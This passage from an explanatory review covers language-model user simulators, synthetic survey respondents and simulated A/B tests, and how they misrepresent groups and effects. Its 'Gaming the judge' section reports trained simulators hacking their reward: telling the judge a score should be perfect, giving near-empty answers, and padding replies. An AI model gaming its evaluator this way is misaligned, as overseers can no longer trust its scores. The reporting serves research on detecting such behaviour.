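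**Passing for the real user.** *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (June 2026) proposes a third reward and calls the method Turing-RL. The judge, the large open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, reads a user's earlier messages and two possible next ones, one real and one simulated. It rates which the user wrote on a scale where 1 means clearly the real message, 4 means it can't tell, and 7 means clearly the simulated one. The reward is

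reward = (min(score, 5) − 1) ÷ 6

A score of 4 earns a reward of 0.5, and a score of 5 earns 0.67. The reward is capped there, even for scores of 6 and 7, because a rating much more human than a real person's message probably reflects a weakness in the judge. The team saw this in early experiments. A separate penalty discourages replies that are much longer or shorter than the real one.

The team started three models from the same SFT version of Qwen3-8B and gave each a different reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in the training, rated Turing-RL the most human-like on both chats and Reddit discussions. Turing-RL also matched the similarity-trained model on similarity to the real reply. Then 360 people tried to pick out the real message, making 600 judgements for each model and data set. The table gives the share of judgements in which they picked the simulated one:

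| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 49% | 41% |
| Similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

A perfect simulator would score 50% in the human test, because nobody could tell its messages from real ones. On chat, SFT and the similarity reward had already reached that level. The paper treats Turing-RL's 57% as a win, and the difference from the other two models is statistically significant, but the score means that people found the simulated messages more convincing than the real ones. This is a mild form of what the cap was meant to prevent. On Reddit, Turing-RL and the similarity reward both clearly improved on SFT. The human test therefore gives little reason to prefer Turing-RL to the similarity reward. People were also generally worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at spotting the real message, so fooling them is a fairly easy test.

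The two comparisons of rewards gave conflicting results. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, log-probability was by far the best reward and the judge's score did very badly. In the Turing-RL experiments, log-probability did worse than both judge-based rewards. One likely reason is the difference in judges, since Gandhi and colleagues used a model with 3 billion parameters and the Turing-RL team used one with 397 billion. The Turing-RL team also left out the part of the log-probability method that trains directly on the real reply, because they found training more stable without it. They didn't include the log-probability model in their human test, so people have never compared it with Turing-RL.

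### When a model ranks the pairs

In UserMirrorer, a real person's choice determines which output is better. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, November 2026), which simulates psychotherapy patients, has no real conversations to compare with, so a model ranks the outputs. *SimAI* describes each patient with a graph of events, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations, with arrows showing what triggers or reinforces what. For example, anxiety may lead a patient to avoid talking about a problem, which increases isolation and, in turn, anxiety.

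The system uses two models. The Observer reads a patient's profile and draws the graph, and the Actor plays the patient in conversation with a simulated therapist. Some of the graph's arrows start out hidden, as though the patient were not yet aware of them, and may emerge during the conversation.

To make the DPO pairs, the Actor holds several conversations from the same graph. The Observer then reconstructs the graph from each conversation, and the conversations are ranked by how closely the reconstruction matches the original. This rewards the Actor for behaving consistently with the patient's psychology without tying it to particular wording.

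The weakness is that this process uses no conversations with real patients. GPT-5 expanded 516 published case reports into 3,096 patient profiles. It also drew the graphs that the Observer was first trained on, and the Actor's first training examples were conversations between two models. If the Observer has wrongly learned that one symptom causes another, the Actor's responses rank higher when they reproduce that error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the graph and the conversation doesn't establish that the graph captures how real people work.

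Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees each wrote a patient profile for a condition they knew well, then interviewed SimAI and three other simulators for 15 minutes each. SimAI had the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5, and one evaluator praised its short, exhausted answers when it played a severely depressed patient. It scored below the best of the other simulators for staying in role consistently (3.87 against 4.47) and for challenging the interviewer (3.63 against 3.90). These ratings measure how realistic the simulated patients seem to clinicians, which is useful for training but is weaker evidence than a comparison with real interviews.

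### One real reply out of many

Training data normally contain one real reply for each situation, although the person could have said many other things. In one of the Turing-RL team's chats, the real user changed the subject, while every model stayed on topic. A similarity reward would give a sensible follow-up question a low score here, even though the same user might well have asked it on another day.

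Over many situations, this can also remove variety. When nothing in the records distinguishes one person from another, a simulator rewarded for matching each real reply does best by always giving the most common one, like the simulator that answered "refund" every time. The log-probability reward avoids this problem for the same reason next-token training does.

DPO has the same fault as the matching reward in a less obvious form. Suppose 60% of customers complain about a late parcel and 40% let it go, and that complaining is the accepted output in 60% of the pairs and letting it go in the other 40%. The average loss is lowest when the model's implied probability that complaining is preferred is 0.6, which requires the two rewards to differ by 0.405. With β at 0.1, the gap between the two log-probabilities has to change by ten times that, or 4.05, which multiplies the odds of complaining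 by about 58. A model that started at 50/50 would end up at about 98/2, even though the pairs contained the right share of patient customers.

Liu and colleagues write in their survey that conventional DPO trains assistants as if everyone had the same preferences, which often skews the model towards the majority. Some variants instead learn several types of preference, and others minimise the loss for whichever group the model serves worst. These variants might also help simulators, provided the training data record which group each user belongs to.

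Accuracy scores don't show whether a simulator's behaviour has become less varied. Wei and colleagues define the goal of UserMirrorer as matching the distribution of real behaviour, but they mainly test it by counting correct choices. The Turing-RL team generated only one reply per situation for its trained models, so it could not measure how much replies to the same situation vary. Wu and colleagues leave diversity to future work.

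Preference optimisation doesn't always make simulated users more alike. For SimAI, Li and colleagues simulated each patient four times and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. Training the Actor raised this measure from 0.36 to 0.39. They had no repeated interviews with real patients, so they couldn't tell how much variation would be realistic.

### Gaming the judge

A model trained against a judge may learn to raise its scores instead of imitating people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *OdysSim*, where they trained simulators on 23 tasks. One task, Sotopia, uses role-played social situations, and a judge scores the conversation on several dimensions, including the relationship between the characters. The model learned to insert remarks meant for the judge, such as a claim that the relationship score should be perfect. A detector found such behaviour in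 roughly 20% to 25% of cases, and penalising it during training brought the detected rate close to zero. But the detector is also a language model, and training against it could teach the simulator to inflate its scores in ways the detector misses.

Judges that subtract points for errors caused a different failure. On one set of tasks, the simulator began giving nearly empty answers like "I'm fine", because such answers contain few errors. Zhou and colleagues stopped this by replacing the error count with a scoring guide and adding rewards for matching the length and vocabulary of the real reply. However, the added rewards partly bring back the imitation of surface wording that Wu and colleagues wanted to avoid.

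By contrast, Gandhi and colleagues' judge-trained models wrote far too much. They repeated details from the conversation, asked needless questions, copied earlier lines word for word, and put several alternative replies in brackets so that one might match. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these tricks, but new ones appeared. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the team considered too expensive to use as the judge in training. A stronger judge probably helps, but the Turing-RL team's much larger judge also had weaknesses that the simulator exploited before the team introduced the cap.

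Testing with a different judge from the one used in training can expose tricks that work on only one model. Wu and colleagues and the Turing-RL team did this, but Zhou and colleagues used the same judge for both. Their final model averaged 64.6 across the 23 tasks, up from 41.1 before it learned from the reward-trained models, and some of that gain may come from learning what this judge scores highly. Customer-service conversations, which were not part of the training, provide better evidence. The simulator's reactions to an AI agent matched those of real customers with a score of 93.2, close to the 93.5 for real customers matched against one another.

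## Which groups simulated survey answers misrepresent

A simulated survey can misrepresent a group in four ways. It can get the group's average answer wrong. It can make its members seem more alike than they are, which researchers call flattening. It can exaggerate how much the group differs from others. It can also portray the group as outsiders imagine it, an error called misportrayal.

A wrong average is the easiest error to find. Researchers compare the level, which is the share of the simulated group that gives an answer, with the share among real members. Exaggerated differences appear in the contrast, which is the gap between two groups' levels. Flattening appears only in the spread of answers. If half of a group rates a politician 2 out of 10 and the other half 8, a simulator that always answers 5 has the right average but no spread.

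Detecting misportrayal requires two human samples, one of group members answering for themselves and one of outsiders answering as they think a member would. Suppose disabled people rate how much their disability limits them at 2.0 out of 5 on average, outsiders guess 3.5, and the model playing a disabled person averages 3.2. The model's average is 1.2 points from the members' and only 0.3 from the outsiders', so the model has reproduced the outsiders' idea of the group.

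### A correct total with every group wrong

Many published checks of simulated surveys compare only the overall result, where errors about groups can cancel out. In this invented example, 400 Democrats, 200 independents and 400 Republicans say whether they support a new law:

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Everyone | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 65% | 50% | 35% | 50% | 30 points |
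| Simulator A | 90% | 60% | 5% | 50% | 85 points |
| Simulator B | 52% | 46% | 50% | 50% | 2 points |

Both simulators match the overall result exactly but get every group wrong. Simulator A nearly triples the gap between the parties, and simulator B almost removes it.

The errors cancel only for this mix of people. In a state with 30% Democrats, 10% independents and 60% Republicans, real support would be 45.5%, but simulator A would predict 36% and simulator B about 50%. Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, or counting some respondents more than others. Weighting by party can't fix these simulators, because the mix of parties is already right and the errors are in the answers.

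Simulator A also illustrates why flattening and exaggerated differences often occur together. For a yes/no question, the variance of a group's answers is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. Among Republicans that is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23 for real people and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.05 in the simulation. The variance across everyone has two parts:

total variance = average variance within the groups + variance between the groups' averages

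The total variance is 0.25 for both real and simulated respondents, because half of each group supports the law. Among real people, 0.232 of that variance is within parties and 0.018 is between them. For simulator A, 0.103 is within parties and 0.147 is between them. Party therefore accounts for 7% of the variance among real people and 59% in the simulation. An analyst with only the simulated data would conclude that people's views of this law depend largely on their party.

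### What the first studies found

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine language models with those of 60 groups of Americans on Pew Research Center survey questions. The models' opinions differed from those of a typical group about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch. The models reflected the opinions of people over 65 and widowed people especially poorly. These models are long obsolete, but the study made it normal to check simulated answers group by group.

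In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play respondents from the American National Election Studies and rate how warmly each felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but individual ratings varied less from person to person.

The relationships in the simulated data were much less accurate. Political scientists use regression to estimate how far a rating changes with, for example, a respondent's age or party. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (Porter, 2026) reports that 48% of the relationships estimated from ChatGPT's answers differed significantly from those in the human data. Nearly a third of that 48%, or about 15% of all the relationships, had the opposite sign. A researcher using these answers could report, for example, that older people like a group more when they actually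 like it less.

Low variation also makes simulated results look more certain than they are. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents, so halving the standard deviation reduces the standard error as much as quadrupling the sample would. The smaller standard error makes false findings more likely to pass a significance test.

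Bisbee and colleagues also found that small changes in prompt wording altered the distribution of answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. A company that polls simulated voters every month could therefore report a shift in opinion when only the model had changed.

### Pew's experiment with digital twins

Pew Research Center published its own test of simulated surveys on 30 September 2026, five weeks before the US midterm elections. Pew's Michael Dimock listed synthetic polls among the year's challenges for pollsters and wrote that they "are not reliable substitutes for public opinion" (quoted in Bessette Pitney Text, *Why Polling Is Difficult This year*, 2026).

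*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares high-quality polls with the answers of digital twins, which responded from profiles of survey respondents. It concludes that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The results also changed with the AI model.

One chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), describes the same pattern that simulator A showed. The synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

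A likely cause is that reinforcement learning sharpens the answers of instruction-tuned models, making common answers even more common. Suppose sharpening squares the odds of each answer. Support of 65% among Democrats then becomes 77.5%, and support of 35% among Republicans becomes 22.5%, so the gap grows from 30 points to 55. But if 95% of one group and 80% of another agree with a statement, squaring the odds gives 99.7% and 94.1%, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to about 6. Sharpening could therefore exaggerate differences on divisive questions and understate them on questions where most people agree.

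The larger errors for Republicans fit earlier evidence. Porter describes a Pew summary from May 2026 which reported that AI estimates represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, stereotype demographic groups and understate disagreement. Peng and colleagues found that the Columbia twins did better for people with moderate politics. The models tested in SimBench were less accurate when the prompt named a political group.

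### Other tests of the same groups

Verasight, a survey company, has run several similar tests. It sells access to human respondents, so it benefits when simulated ones do badly. For the first test, Verasight and the polling analyst G. Elliott Morris gave language models descriptions of real survey respondents and had the models answer as those people. According to results quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the models missed the real figures for approval of President Trump and for voting intention in congressional elections by between 4 and 23 percentage points. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and the error for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump reached 15 points.

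Some of the apparent error for small groups comes from sampling error in the human survey. With ten real respondents in a group, the standard error on a share near 50% is about 16 points, so a 30-point gap between the simulated and human shares could be partly chance. With 150 respondents, the standard error is about 4 points, and chance would rarely produce a 15-point gap.

The best overall figures in that test depended on errors cancelling out. According to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the estimate of Trump's approval was only about four points off, although the model had turned about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump into supporters. If 55% of the sample disapproved, that error alone would add 11 points to his approval. The model must then also have missed at least seven points of real approval elsewhere in the sample.

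Verasight then gave the model more information about each person. The resulting twins were within about two points on Trump's approval but up to 12.8 points off on newer questions. Pollsters have asked about presidential approval for decades, so the model's training text contains many published results on it, but little or nothing about a proposal that reached the news last month. New polls are most useful for recent proposals like these. Pew's report has a separate chapter on "timely and topical" questions.

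Verasight's twins gave answers for party groups that were 10 to 14 points off because they were too close to an even split, as with simulator B. Pew's twins instead exaggerated the differences between groups. The two teams used different questions and prompts, and Pew's finding covers demographic groups in general. Even so, the conflict means that users of simulated polls can't assume every difference between groups is too large and scale it down.

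Simulated respondents also omit some answers that people give. In the first Verasight test, the best model almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of people did. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* compared a model's answers with those of 2,000 US adults, using questions that pollsters and market researchers submitted in December 2025. On both political and non-political questions, the model never chose some of the options that people chose. Missing an option that 3% of the public chooses may matter little in a national poll, but the people who choose it may be concentrated in one group. If they all belong to a group that makes up a tenth of the population, the simulation omits the answer given by 30% of that group.

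### Groups as outsiders see them

Survey questions with fixed options can reveal errors in a group's simulated answers and in the differences between groups, but misportrayal is often easier to see in free text. A blind person asked about income tax will usually talk about income tax, while a model playing that person may bring the answer back to blindness because it is the most distinctive detail in the prompt.

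In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue that models misportray these groups because of how developers train them. Most text on the internet doesn't state who wrote it. A passage that mentions blind people may come from a blind writer or from someone else describing them, and next-token training treats both alike. A model prompted to answer "as a blind person" can therefore draw on either kind of text.

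The paper also attributes flattening to training, because a model that learns to produce likely answers loses the variety within a group. Most of that loss, though, comes from instruction tuning rather than next-token training.

Wang and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4, in studies with 3,200 people and 16 demographic identities. They asked members of a group to answer for themselves and outsiders to answer as members, then compared both sets with the models' answers. For some groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. The models' answers also varied less than the members' did. The models date from 2023, and those of late 2026 could give different results for particular groups, although it would still be unclear who wrote a text.

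The paper mainly argues that misportrayal harms groups with a history of being spoken for, and that this harm is worse than the harm a wrong election forecast does to people who relied on it. Relatives, doctors and charities, for example, have often described disabled people's needs for them. Researchers who replace these participants with a model repeat the practice and take away their opportunity to contradict what others say about them. Flattening also has a history, in stereotypes that treat the members of a minority as interchangeable. The paper's third concern is that a prompt containing only a race or gender implies that this identity explains everything the person thinks.

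If better models made simulations accurate, they would no longer spread false beliefs about a group, but its members would still have no say in the research. This matters little when a company tests the layout of a form on simulated users before showing it to real ones. It would matter much more if a public body used simulated disabled people to decide which services to cut, because real disabled people would lose their only chance to be heard.

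Wang and colleagues propose three changes to the prompt or settings for researchers who still want to use simulations:

- To reduce misportrayal, replace the label with a name common in the group, because people who write under such names are more likely to be members than people who write about the group.
- To reduce flattening, raise the temperature.
- If the aim is only to collect a wide range of answers, vary the simulated people by something other than sensitive demographics, such as personality or habits.

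In their tests, these measures reduced the problems but did not eliminate them. The authors recommend using simulations to supplement human participants, for instance in a pilot study, and urge caution about replacing people with simulations.

Each remedy has limits. A name also suggests an age and social class, so it may introduce new stereotypes. Raising the temperature makes all unlikely answers more common, whether or not members of the group hold those views. It may also not be enough, since Grief-Albert and colleagues had already raised it for the instruction-tuned models that did badly in their test.

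To estimate a group's opinions, it may help more to ask the model for overall percentages than to have it simulate individuals. Prolific, another company that supplies human participants, surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer products and tried to reproduce the results with a language model. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, simulating individuals from demographic descriptions tripled the error in the distribution of answers compared with asking for the overall result. Doudkin had found an effect in the same direction with simulated panels. The percentages may still be wrong for some groups, but asking for them directly avoids giving hundreds of simulated people the same stereotyped answer.

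### Answers that sound good

People tend to give survey answers that others would approve of, such as claiming to vote more often than they do, and language models have a similar tendency. In *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a standard personality test and varied the number of questions in each prompt. More questions made it easier to infer that the text was a personality test, and the scores moved towards traits that people admire, such as being agreeable, conscientious and calm. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, and Llama 3's by 0.98. Paraphrasing the questions and changing their order did not remove the effect.

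That study didn't ask the models to imitate anyone, and both models are now old. But answers from the Columbia twins, which each imitated a person, leaned the same way on trust in others and taxes for healthcare.

Simulators' tendency to underreport views that most people disapprove of misrepresents some groups more than others. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another would admit to such a view, but the simulator produces it 5% of the time for both. The error is 25 points for the first group and 5 for the second, and the real 20-point difference between them disappears. Researchers who study prejudice, drug use or distrust of doctors are often looking for such differences.

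Comparing a simulation with survey answers can also understate how much it misrepresents people. If real respondents hide disapproved views too, a simulator could match the survey perfectly and still be wrong about what people believe or do. Records of behaviour, such as whether someone voted, are a better test where they exist.

### Close matches, and the faults of human panels

Simulated surveys sometimes come close to human ones. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, reports on research led by the London School of Economics and New York University that compared one synthetic platform with seven online sampling services. The synthetic answers closely matched those of the human panels, which included 7,755 people in the UK. Porter mentions a test on Chilean survey data with excellent results on some questions about trust, though accuracy varied substantially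 between questions and demographic groups.

Elections provide a stricter test because forecasts can be checked against the votes. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races. The synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties' candidates by 8.3 points and same-day polling averages missed it by 6.4, both measured as root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight. The synthetic error was 30% larger, but the human polls also had large errors. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that polls got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Errors in one election tend to run the same way across states, so the 14 races provide less evidence than 14 independent tests would. The test also covers whole electorates, so it doesn't show whether the synthetic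 voters were accurate for any group within them.

Defenders of simulation can fairly object that critics often compare it with an ideal survey that few clients can afford. Many commercial polls use opt-in panels, which anyone can join for payment, and some members answer without reading the questions. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways of dealing with such people in a survey taken just after the 2024 election. All three slightly increased the survey's overestimate of support for the Democrats. Bogus respondents tended to say that they had voted for the winner, Trump, so their false answers had offset part of this error. Human surveys, too, can therefore produce a good overall figure because their errors cancel out.

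Pew's own surveys use a probability panel, which selects people at random instead of accepting volunteers. *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) says that Pew does not use AI to model public opinion. According to Pew Research Center, a cheat could earn far more on opt-in sites than on its panel. Someone running five AI accounts on opt-in sites, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece, could make $30,000 a month. On Pew's panel, each person has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month at an average of $11, so a cheat could make at most about $22 a month.

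Such fraud also weakens comparisons between synthetic answers and those from opt-in panels. If language models already write some of a panel's answers, any close match will partly reflect agreement between models.

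## Predicting purchases and the results of experiments

Answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to spending money, and people often say they would buy a product and then don't. A simulator that reproduces stated intentions, as in the Colgate-Palmolive study, can therefore still predict sales poorly.

Simulated people also tend to act on their opinions more consistently than real people do. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data from a climate change experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Participants' belief in climate change barely predicted how many trees they would work to have planted (a correlation of 0.11). The correlation was 0.39 when GPT-4o-mini answered in their place, and 0.75 when the prompt told the model to work out each person's values and beliefs first.

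Companies usually want to know how a change would affect behaviour. An A/B test measures this by randomly showing each visitor one of two versions of a page. The difference in purchase rate between the two groups is called the treatment effect.

### Matching both averages and missing the effect

Suppose, as an invented example, that a shop tests a new product page and also runs the test on two simulators:

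| | Old page | New page | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | 5.0% | 5.4% | +0.4 |
| Simulator A | 5.3% | 5.1% | −0.2 |
| Simulator B | 8.0% | 8.4% | +0.4 |

Simulator A is within 0.3 points of the real purchase rate for both pages, yet it picks the wrong winner. Simulator B is ten times as far off, but it gets the effect exactly right because it overestimates both pages equally. The accuracy of the effect depends on the difference between the two errors:

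error in the effect = error for the new page − error for the old page

For simulator A, this is −0.3 − 0.3 = −0.6 points, which is larger in size than the real effect. Most changes to a page shift purchases only slightly, so an error that looks small in a purchase rate can easily reverse the result.

Some of the error does cancel in practice. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) averaged six models' simulated survey answers and compared them with real answers from 12 countries. The average error was 19.9 points for the share of people in one country who chose an answer, and 16.6 points for the difference in that share between two countries. Subtracting one country's share from another's removed the errors that the models made in every country, but not the errors particular to each.

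### Simulated customers who stay interested

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated decisions with real purchases, using 2,790 chats between an AI sales agent and parents who were using a Chinese matchmaking service to find a partner for their adult child. The parent paid in 793 of the chats. Chen cut these off at the payment so that later messages couldn't reveal the outcome.

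A model wrote the parent's next message at up to three points in each of 374 chats, using the parent's profile and the real conversation so far. A second model rated this message and the real one as resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering a purchase (3) or deciding to buy (4). The table gives the average simulated rating minus the average real one. The last two rows come from samples of 200 chats.

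| Simulator | Parents who didn't buy | Parents who bought |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.40 | +0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.43 | +0.10 |
| Claude, told that it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 |

Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?" Among parents who didn't buy, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of Claude's. The share considering a purchase was 21.9% for the real parents and 40.1% for Claude, though Claude didn't produce more decisions to buy. Even for buyers, the match was less close than the average suggests, with a "considering" share of 33.7% for the real parents and 46.6% for Claude.

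Chen concludes that prompting can't fix this, because allowing the simulated parents to lose interest only moved the error from non-buyers to buyers. But a perfect simulator would show the same pattern. Suppose that at some point in a chat half of the parents write "busy" and half ask the price, and nothing earlier distinguishes them. Most of those who write "busy" won't buy. A simulator that gives each reply half the time is exactly right, but its simulated parents will seem too keen compared with the non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the buyers.

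With the real mix of buyers and non-buyers, the instructed simulator's average error is about 0.02 of a stage, compared with 0.31 for the original. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary simulated customers are too interested, but weak evidence that an instruction can't correct their average interest.

The error also depended on what the sales agent had just done. After a sales pitch, the customer was considering a purchase in 75.2% of Claude's messages, compared with 45.3% of the real ones. After a neutral question, the two rates differed by about one percentage point. A company that used this simulator to compare two sales scripts would probably overrate the pushier one.

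Prompted models make a similar mistake when they play shoppers on a website. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, collected 31,865 real Amazon sessions, of which 86% ended without a purchase. In sessions held out for testing, each model received everything the shopper had seen and done so far and had to predict the next action. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the prompted models, predicted 11.86% of actions correctly. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model fine-tuned on other sessions, predicted 17.26% correctly.

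Those scores required an exact match, down to the words of a search, although many different clicks may be reasonable. The final action is a fairer test because the shopper either bought something or closed the window. DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 20.0% on that choice, and the fine-tuned Qwen had 33.9%. If purchases were as common in the test sessions as in the full data, a program that always predicted a purchase would score about 24%.

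The prompted models bought too often and carried on when the real shopper had left. They also rarely corrected a search. One person searched for "disney gift" and then for "disney gift card". The fine-tuned model predicted the second search, but Claude clicked on a gift card instead. Lu and colleagues suspect that developers have optimised models to complete tasks, which in a shop means buying something. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were given the text of each page but not the product pictures.

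### How missing exits distort a sales forecast

Errors in the rate at which simulated shoppers leave a site compound with each page. Suppose, in another invented example, that 30% of real shoppers leave at each of the five pages before the checkout, so 17% (0.7⁵) reach it. If only 15% of simulated shoppers leave at each page, 44% reach the checkout, and the sales forecast is 2.6 times the real figure.

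The error varies between designs, so the shop can't correct it by dividing every forecast by 2.6. Suppose the shop adds a page of customer reviews, where people leave at the usual rate, and the reviews make those who reach the checkout 20% more likely to buy. Sales to real shoppers would fall by 16% (0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84), but sales to simulated shoppers would rise by 2% (0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02). A shop that relied on the simulation would therefore add the page and lose sales. A simulator such as UserMirrorer can't represent these losses at all, because it has to choose something from every list.

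### Simulated A/B tests compared with real ones

Lu and colleagues think simulated shoppers could be useful for finding usability problems but are not yet reliable enough for A/B tests. More recent results are mixed.

The most favourable results come from the e-commerce company Shopify. *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) simulated redesigns that 50 shops had already tested on real visitors. For each shop, 600 simulated shoppers browsed both versions of the site in a live browser, using screenshots as well as text. They were told to put off buying unless a product clearly suited them, which may limit the excess purchases that Lu and colleagues found.

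Running on Gemini 3 Flash, the simulation correctly predicted whether a redesign would make visitors more or less likely to put something in their cart at 77% of the shops (95% confidence interval 66% to 87%). The predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.55. Without the buyer profiles, which the team had built from each shop's past browsing data, the simulation predicted the right direction at only 44% of the shops, and the correlation fell to 0.02. Removing the simulated shoppers' memory of the session had a similar effect, because many of them then kept repeating the same steps.

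A similar success rate can mean much less when the real effects are small. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 past tests of marketing material at a large online retailer. For each test, 1,000 simulated customers, each representing a real participant, responded to both versions. The simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 70% of the tests, but always predicting an improvement would have been right in 57%. The real results were also so noisy that two runs of the same test would agree on the direction only 69% of the time.

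Hut and Masoero, both at Amazon, therefore don't treat the 70% as clear evidence of predictive skill. When they sorted the results into launch, reject and inconclusive, the simulation agreed with the real test 41% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. It also greatly exaggerated the effects. Shopify's redesigns were substantial, and its team chose shops with plenty of traffic, so its real results were probably easier to predict.

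Other simulated effects are too small, so a team can't correct every effect by shrinking it by the same factor. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) examined 417 old tests from the website Upworthy in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Using a question lowered the real click rate by 0.116 percentage points. In GPT-4o-mini's predictions of each headline's click rate, it lowered the rate by only 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect.

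### Predicting social science experiments

The best-known result in favour of simulated experiments comes from Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4's predictions of the effects in 70 survey experiments correlated at about 0.85 with the real effects.

As with the Colgate-Palmolive ratings, predictions can correlate highly with the real results and still be the wrong size. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points. Predictions of 3, 6 and 9 points would correlate perfectly with these effects despite being three times too large. Predictions of −1, 1 and 3 points would also correlate perfectly, although the first has the wrong sign. A correlation across many experiments can also be high because the model distinguishes strong interventions from weak ones on different subjects. A campaign team needs to rank several similar messages about one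 subject, which may be much harder.

The model may also have read some of the results during training, but this is unlikely to fully explain how well it predicted them. Persson and colleagues point out that its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects across many studies, including some that took place after its training data ended.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, use a score that includes the size of the effects:

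score = correlation × 2σₐσₕ ÷ (σₐ² + σₕ² + (μₐ − μₕ)²)

Here μ is the average of the effects and σ is their standard deviation. The subscript a stands for the simulation and h for humans. For the predictions of 3, 6 and 9 points, the second factor is 0.18, so the score is 0.18 even though the correlation is perfect.

The team reran 12 classic experiments on ten models with four kinds of persona prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest, at 0.265, when instructed to act as a participant, while an ideal human replication would score about 0.93. The correlation alone never exceeded 0.31, so the size of the effects was not the main problem. The models could usually identify these famous experiments but still failed to reproduce them, so training a model on descriptions of a result doesn't guarantee that its simulation will produce that result.

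The 0.31 and the 0.85 come from different kinds of tests. Survey experiments typically change a text and measure an opinion, while the classic studies include games and reasoning problems. Liu and colleagues also tested mostly small or fast models. Agreement with people was worst in the strategic games, and Gao and colleagues (2025) had found a similar weakness in a simple money game. According to Persson and colleagues, neither advanced prompting nor fine-tuning reproduced the spread of people's choices, and the models' choices clustered too heavily on a few options.

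### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

Researchers often check simulated answers against real ones and then trust the simulation to predict an effect. Li and Ji tested this practice on the climate experiment, which compared 11 interventions, such as writing a letter as one's future self, with no intervention. They used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are all small and now old. These are the average errors on a scale from 0 to 100:

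| | Error in a person's answers | Error in an intervention's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Two simple regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The regressions had the advantage of training on real answers, which hardly improved their predictions of individual answers but halved their error in predicting the effects.

Li and Ji also chose a prompt the way a company would have to, without knowing the experiment's result. They picked the one whose simulated answers best matched those of a sample of people who had received no intervention. That prompt, which included the answers of six similar people, made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of tree planting, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The prompt about values and beliefs made the predicted effects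 more accurate in eight of the nine, even though it made belief and action agree far too closely. Two further experiments, in 12 and 27 countries, also showed no consistent relationship between how realistic the simulated answers were and how accurate the predicted effects were.

A simulated experiment may also be wrong because the simulated people differ between conditions. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that changing the price in a prompt can change other things about the simulated situation. If a bottle of olive oil costs $30 instead of $8, for instance, the model may simulate a richer customer or a more expensive shop. Sales would then fall less than in a real test, where the same kinds of customer see both prices. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) calls this "user drift" and explains that it can make an effect look larger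 or smaller than it is.

### Checks before a simulated A/B test decides anything

A product team can find many of these faults by testing the simulator on changes whose real effects it already knows:

- Simulate past A/B tests of the same kind, including the failures, and compare the effects as well as the purchase rates. The team should not have used these tests to build the simulator or choose its prompts. Tests with unpublished results are best, because the model can't have read them.
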